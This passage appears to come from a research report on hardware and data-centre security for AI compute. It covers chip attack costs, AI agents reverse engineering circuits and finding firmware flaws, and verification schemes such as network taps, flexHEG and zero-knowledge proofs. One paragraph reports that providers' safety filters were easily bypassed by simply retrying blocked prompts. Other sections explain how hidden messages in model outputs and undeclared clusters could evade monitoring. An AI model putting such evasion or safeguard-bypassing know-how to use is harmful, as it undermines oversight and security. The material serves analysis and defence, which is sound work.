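Attackers can buy the same model of server as the target's and practise until the attack works reliably, and monitoring at the target's data centre cannot interrupt that work. Shen and Qin developed their attack on a commercially available AMD processor and motherboard.

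It helps to split the cost of an attack into two parts:

c = F / m + v

F is the cost of developing the attack, m is the number of times the attacker uses it, and v is the cost of each use. Practice adds to F, but makes each later attempt quicker and less likely to fail. Monitoring affects v and q, because someone still has to get into the building, fit the equipment and avoid leaving a record. A rehearsal at home can't fully reproduce the guards' routines or show which recordings somebody will check. Monitoring affects neither v nor q if the attack never involves the target's building, such as when the attacker extracts a key from their own server.

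### How AI changes the cost

AI mainly reduces F, the cost of understanding a chip or its firmware well enough to attack it. Shen and Qin's work shows how large that cost can be. In 2021, AMD disclosed the flaw behind their first attack, but with so little technical detail that Shen and Qin had to reconstruct it by reverse engineering. They published a working attack in 2026. AI agents are becoming good at this kind of analysis.

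*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could understand circuits they had not designed. In one case study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout file of a small 7-nanometre circuit with about 1,900 gates and no internal names. The model wrote its own tools to extract the connections, corrected a mistake in its extraction and produced a readable description of the circuit. The description matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The whole task took less than ten minutes.

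In further tests, the researchers rearranged a circuit's structure, without changing what it did, to try to make it harder to understand. They saw no clear effect on the agents' success. With only four to ten valid runs in each condition, they could have missed a modest effect, but a designer should not count on this method.

The circuits were tiny. The main one had 2,072 cells, while the 28-nanometre chip that Puschner and colleagues photographed had about 700 times as many on less than a square millimetre. The agents also started from layout files, whereas a thief with a finished chip would first have to grind it down and photograph it. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out any task that involved extracting secrets.

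Safety filters provided little protection. The provider's filter stopped 7 of 44 runs in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched a circuit for planted defects. Identical instructions passed the filter on other attempts, so a blocked user could try again. The researchers recorded no refusals from the Chinese model DeepSeek-flash.

#### Finding flaws in firmware

The evidence is stronger for firmware. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026) used AI agents to search three open-source root-of-trust projects, including Caliptra and OpenTitan. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. In a separate test, the system found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware using its strongest model.

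This should help defenders, because they can search a design for flaws before manufacture, when they can still fix its read-only code. Mjolnir also looks for missing protections against voltage glitches, though it does not carry out physical attacks. It has scanned more than 800 proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects.

Attackers can run similar searches on the same public code, and they need only one bug that the maintainers missed. When MacDonald and colleagues ran a cheaper model five times, 16 of the 25 issues they compared appeared in only one run. An attacker who runs a model more times than the defenders may therefore find issues they missed. Closed firmware like AMD's is harder to search this way, but Shen and Qin have shown that outsiders can reverse engineer it.

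Defenders also have to get fixes onto real machines. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw that an internal AI model had helped find in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware. Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Google's AI found the same flaw independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), so others with capable models could probably have found it too. Flaws of this kind could give an intruder the control over start-up firmware that attacks like FABRICKED require, although this one doesn't break a TEE by itself.

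#### What still takes a laboratory or a visit

The August 2026 TechRadar opinion article *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* argues that hardware vulnerabilities still require specialist expertise. The results on reverse engineering and firmware published in November weaken that argument for analysis, but not for work with probes and microscopes. AI may help with that physical work too. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) explores agents that look for secrets leaking through effects such as timing or power use, though it notes that researchers had not systematically studied this use of language models. O'Gara and colleagues also report that electron microscopes and the ion beams used to edit chips are getting cheaper.

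None of this helps an attacker get an interposer past a guard. AI makes physical monitoring less useful mainly by making software attacks cheaper, because an attacker with a working software attack has no reason to risk visiting the site. The saving changes little for someone who can already pay for an attack on a very valuable model. In the earlier example, cutting the gang's costs from $1 million to $100,000 raises the chance of detection needed to deter it only from 48 to 50 percent. Lower costs probably have a larger effect on how many people can attempt an attack.

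### Attack types and monitoring stages

The table below assumes the monitors are competent and answer to someone other than the attacker. "Prevented" means monitoring can stop the attack before the attacker gains anything. "Detectable" means monitoring can reveal the attack, but possibly too late. "Untouched" means monitoring at that stage makes no difference.

| Attack | Design and manufacture | Shipping and arrival | Installed and in use |
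|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the masks | Detectable, by imaging a sample chip | Detectable, if the buyer has the layout and destroys a sample | Untouched |
| Trojan in the dopants | Detectable, but with difficulty | Untouched by ordinary checks | Untouched |
| Root secret copied in the factory | Detectable, if an independent observer is watching | Untouched | Untouched |
| Interposer fitted in transit | Untouched | Prevented, if inspectors open the case and find it before use | Detectable, while it remains in place |
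| Attestation key copied in transit | Untouched | Detectable, by a tamper switch or recording | Untouched |
| Outsider tries to fit an interposer in the data centre | Untouched | Untouched | Prevented, if guards stop the visitor |
| Technician fits an interposer and leaves it there | Untouched | Untouched | Detectable, by opening the case |
| Technician copies a key in one visit | Untouched | Untouched | Detectable, but only from records of the visit |
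| Operator gives a state access under a secret order | Untouched | Untouched | Detectable, but only by monitors outside that state's control |
| Owner smuggles a GPU abroad | Untouched | Detectable, from delivery records | Detectable, by location checks or inspections |
| Thief extracts a key from their own server | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Host attacks through software | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched by physical monitoring |

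## Verification that does not rest on trusted chips

Guards, cameras and inspections can protect a chip's secret, but anyone checking the chip must still trust what it signs. Two rival governments may never find a chip they both trust. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build one. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposes a way to check what a data centre ran without trusting any of its processors.

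### The case against a shared chip

The argument has three premises:

1. Neither side can rule out a hidden change to a complex chip. Dopant Trojans are one example. Cankaya adds that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.
2. Chip makers answer to governments. A rival is unlikely to believe that a company would resist its own government's demands.
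3. New chips take years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate one to four years to add a security feature to all the leading AI chips, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI. If manufacturers started in December 2026, they would finish between 2030 and 2034.

The first two premises are hard to dispute when the states are hostile, because suspicion of a backdoor can wreck an agreement even if no backdoor exists. The third premise matters less for an agreement that is itself a decade away.

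The premises still allow a state to trust chips it made itself, and the proposal depends on this. Cankaya treats every processor as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home. Countries without chip factories would need an ally to make and assemble their chips, though the most sensitive jobs, such as calculating and comparing hashes, need only simple ones.

### Recording, challenging and recomputing

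Suppose State A runs a data centre, and State B wants to check that it uses only AI models on an agreed list. Under Cankaya's proposal, the check would go as follows:

1. State A isolates a group of servers, perhaps with a few hundred AI chips, so that all their traffic with the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to State B. Both states record when each hash arrives.
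3. State A keeps the original traffic and a list of what each batch contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. Later, State B picks some of the hashes at random and challenges State A to explain them.
5. State A feeds the matching traffic into a sealed auditing room inside its own data centre, along with the model and details such as software versions.
6. Three small computer clusters in the room check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation. State A trusts one cluster, State B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
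7. If the clusters agree, the room releases a short verdict to both states.

If State A answered a request with a forbidden model, it could later claim that an approved model wrote the answer. But when the clusters ran the approved model with the same prompt and settings, it would normally produce different text. State A could not submit that text instead, because its hash would not match the one State B already has.

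State A fails the challenge if traffic is missing or a hash does not match. If a recomputation gives a different answer, the two states would investigate, because a technical fault could also be the cause. They would also investigate if the clusters disagreed, and in that case no verdict would leave the room. State B could deliberately use its cluster to cause such a failure and leak one bit of information, so the states would also have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

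The clusters can use ordinary, untrusted GPUs for the heavy computation. A small trusted device gives each GPU the inputs but withholds the result State A claimed, so a rigged GPU can't simply repeat it.

This design makes many of the attacks in earlier sections useless to State A, because State B doesn't rely on attestation reports.

#### Messages hidden in the answers

State A could try to smuggle data past the tap inside ordinary traffic. A model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so its owner could steer the choices to spell out a message. Recomputation limits this, but small rounding differences between runs leave some freedom. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put what remains at about 0.1 bits per token. For a very large data centre, that gives:

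200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in under three days in the worst case, where every GPU is fully busy and State A controls all the answers. The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya argues that this requires only good records, because the number of requests processed together is the only relevant setting that changes while a model is serving users. If that holds in large commercial systems, this channel nearly disappears.

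Packet headers, the addressing information on network traffic, also have fields that can take almost any value. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting these with random numbers that neither state controls. Each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device compares the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If State A chose 1011 and State B chose 0110, the result would be 1101. Either state's number alone makes the result unpredictable to the other.

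### The parts both states must inspect

State B's tap reads State A's confidential traffic, so State A needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. An optical splitter gives State A a copy of everything the tap sends, which State A checks by recalculating the hashes. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both.

State A also passes the signal through its own repeater, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back. This removes any message the tap has hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A second splitter lets State B check that the repeater has not changed the hashes.

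Challenges enter the auditing room through a one-way link, which has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. Both states must inspect the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures that keep signals from bypassing them. They can examine these parts under a microscope or take samples to a laboratory. The parts are much easier to inspect than a processor because they contain no logic in which to hide a Trojan.

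Even good splitters miss traffic that leaves the building on a second cable. Cankaya therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, radio and sound emissions, and everyone who enters and what they touch. The monitoring relies on the adversary being covert, meaning that they do not want to be caught.

Cankaya thinks it is feasible to keep hidden signals below a few thousand bits per second, but does not expect to block all of them. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out. A page of text would take less than a minute, so State A could still run a forbidden model inside the data centre and send out brief answers. To make this harder, State B could leave no room for a hidden model by filling the servers' memory with random data and demanding randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. This process would take tens of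 minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its drives.

The auditing room needs stricter protection because State B's programmable machines work on State A's models there, and even a leak of a few bits might matter. The room could hold as few as three racks, which would make it more practical to guard closely.

Nobody has tested the complete design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 billion. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have cleaned packet headers at full speed on a programmable switch. It is less certain that the cross-checks would survive a determined attack. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

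### Sealing a trusted processor in with the AI chip

The main alternative keeps a trusted chip and tries to protect it better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, flexHEG, which puts a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, or group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor. The processor can then sign a statement that, for example, a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computing. It could also block forbidden work.

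FlexHEG can also protect secrets from the machine's owner. The guarantee processor encrypts a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt them. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

All of this depends on the enclosure and a signing key. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. The technology would also have to be adapted to AI chips that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A permanently sealed server is also hard to repair.

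Rival states could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the states would still need an enclosure that both trusted to protect the comparison. Each state might build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. This is a sensible response to distrust, but it would give the two states much more to inspect than a piece of fused glass.

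Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with other GPUs would take about 3 percent of its computing power, or equivalent extra hardware. An essay published by IFP, a think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years to reach a mature prototype. Its author also worked on flexHEG, so the figure is an advocate's estimate. A version that replaces the server's network card could arrive sooner than a new AI chip, but it would be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

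### Chip designs that outsiders can check

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that outsiders could look for flaws in it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra. Publishing the design is realistic for a small security processor, but the designs of leading AI chips remain secret.

Publishing a chip's design does not remove all suspicion. *International Security Applications* cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards that anyone could read. It suggests that rival states design the chip together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a planted weakness harder to hide. The states would still have to monitor the factory.

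Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect. Users can also arrange the same logic in different ways, so a dishonest factory would struggle to know where to put a Trojan.

An open design makes another mechanism easier to trust, and could be as useful for network taps as for flexHEG. It does not keep a model secret or prove what a machine ran.

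### Replacing the auditing room with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a computation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. For an AI model, State A would prove that it knows weights w for which:

C(x, w) = y

C is the model's published structure, x is the prompt and y is the answer. State A commits to the weights in advance so that every proof refers to the same model. In Cankaya's plan, such proofs could eventually replace the auditing room, and State B's machines would never handle State A's data.

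*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that checking a proof takes little computation and that producing one is the bottleneck, but proving is getting faster. Cankaya cites an earlier system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, *Sable* (2026) reported 92 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 tokens, also on one GPU, though a newer one.

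Random sampling makes these times manageable. As with server inspections, about 3,000 checks would very probably reveal a violation that affects 0.1 percent of the work. At *Sable*'s speed, one GPU would take a little over three days to produce 3,000 proofs, compared with 28 days at the older speed. Spot checks on models of this size no longer seem to fit the IFP essay's description of such proofs for AI as "egregiously expensive".

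*Sable* does not yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so its proofs do not guarantee secrecy. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, but AI chips usually round fractions, and Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce that rounding exactly inside a proof. Evidence for training is weaker. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) added up timings for separate operations on synthetic data instead of proving a complete training run. A proof also covers only the computation that State A declares, so State B would still need taps to look for undeclared computation.

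The four approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What the parties must trust | Readiness | Cost | Hides weights from the machine's owner? | Proves what ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and recomputation | Splitters, one-way links, enclosures and physical monitoring, plus each side's own chips | Untested as a complete system | Not measured; Cankaya aims for under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware | No | Yes, for the work sampled |
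| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and its factory | Early prototypes | Not measured; Petrie and Aarne suggest 1–2% as an acceptable increase | Yes, while the enclosure holds | Yes, while the enclosure holds |
| Open chip designs | The reviewers, the factory and the sampling of chips | Available for small security processors | Not measured for this use | Not alone | Not alone |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | Working for answers from mid-sized models | 92 seconds per proof in *Sable*'s test | No | Yes, for each computation proved |

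### A company and its cloud host

In the earlier example, an AI company rents a server and wants to stop the host from copying its weights. Recomputation can't prevent this because it keeps data from the inspector but assumes that the machine's owner already has it. A dishonest host could run the right model, pass every audit and still copy the weights to a drive. Zero-knowledge proofs don't help either, because whoever produces the proof needs the weights.

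Network taps could help against an intruder who controls the servers remotely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that checking a model's answers makes smuggling data out through those answers at least 200 times slower, which might give the company time to notice. But a host with physical access can avoid the network altogether.

The company therefore still needs confidential computing, despite the weaknesses described earlier. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that current versions are generally unsuitable for models with several terabytes of weights, though encrypted racks like Vera Rubin may ease that limit. FlexHEG addresses this case most directly, if someone can build an enclosure that resists tampering.

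### Two states and a shared limit

Taps and recomputation are better suited to an agreement between two states to limit the computing used to train any one model, because each state already has its own models and mainly needs to prove what it did with them.

Training is harder to check than inference because the chips exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run. The isolated group may therefore have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise the states would have to tap the fastest internal links, and engineers are still working out whether that is practical.

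*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language explanation of Cankaya's proposal, stresses that many pieces still need extensive work. A government negotiating now could not assume the proposed system would be ready by a particular date.

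Even a perfect system would cover only the data centres that the states declare. State A could connect 200,000 GPUs to the taps, pass every challenge, and train a forbidden model on 20,000 more in a building that State B doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat ruling out hidden data centres as a separate task, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it outside their design. FlexHEG, open designs and zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap, since a state can keep older chips that lack guarantee processors and never produce a proof about them.

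*International Security Applications* proposes registering chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and having intelligence agencies look for violations. Few factories make advanced chips, so counting new chips is feasible if those factories cooperate. Chips already sold are harder to count, as the estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China suggests. If a count missed 10 percent of a country's million AI chips, the country could hide 100,000, more than twelve times the number used in the earlier example of an 8,000-GPU training run.
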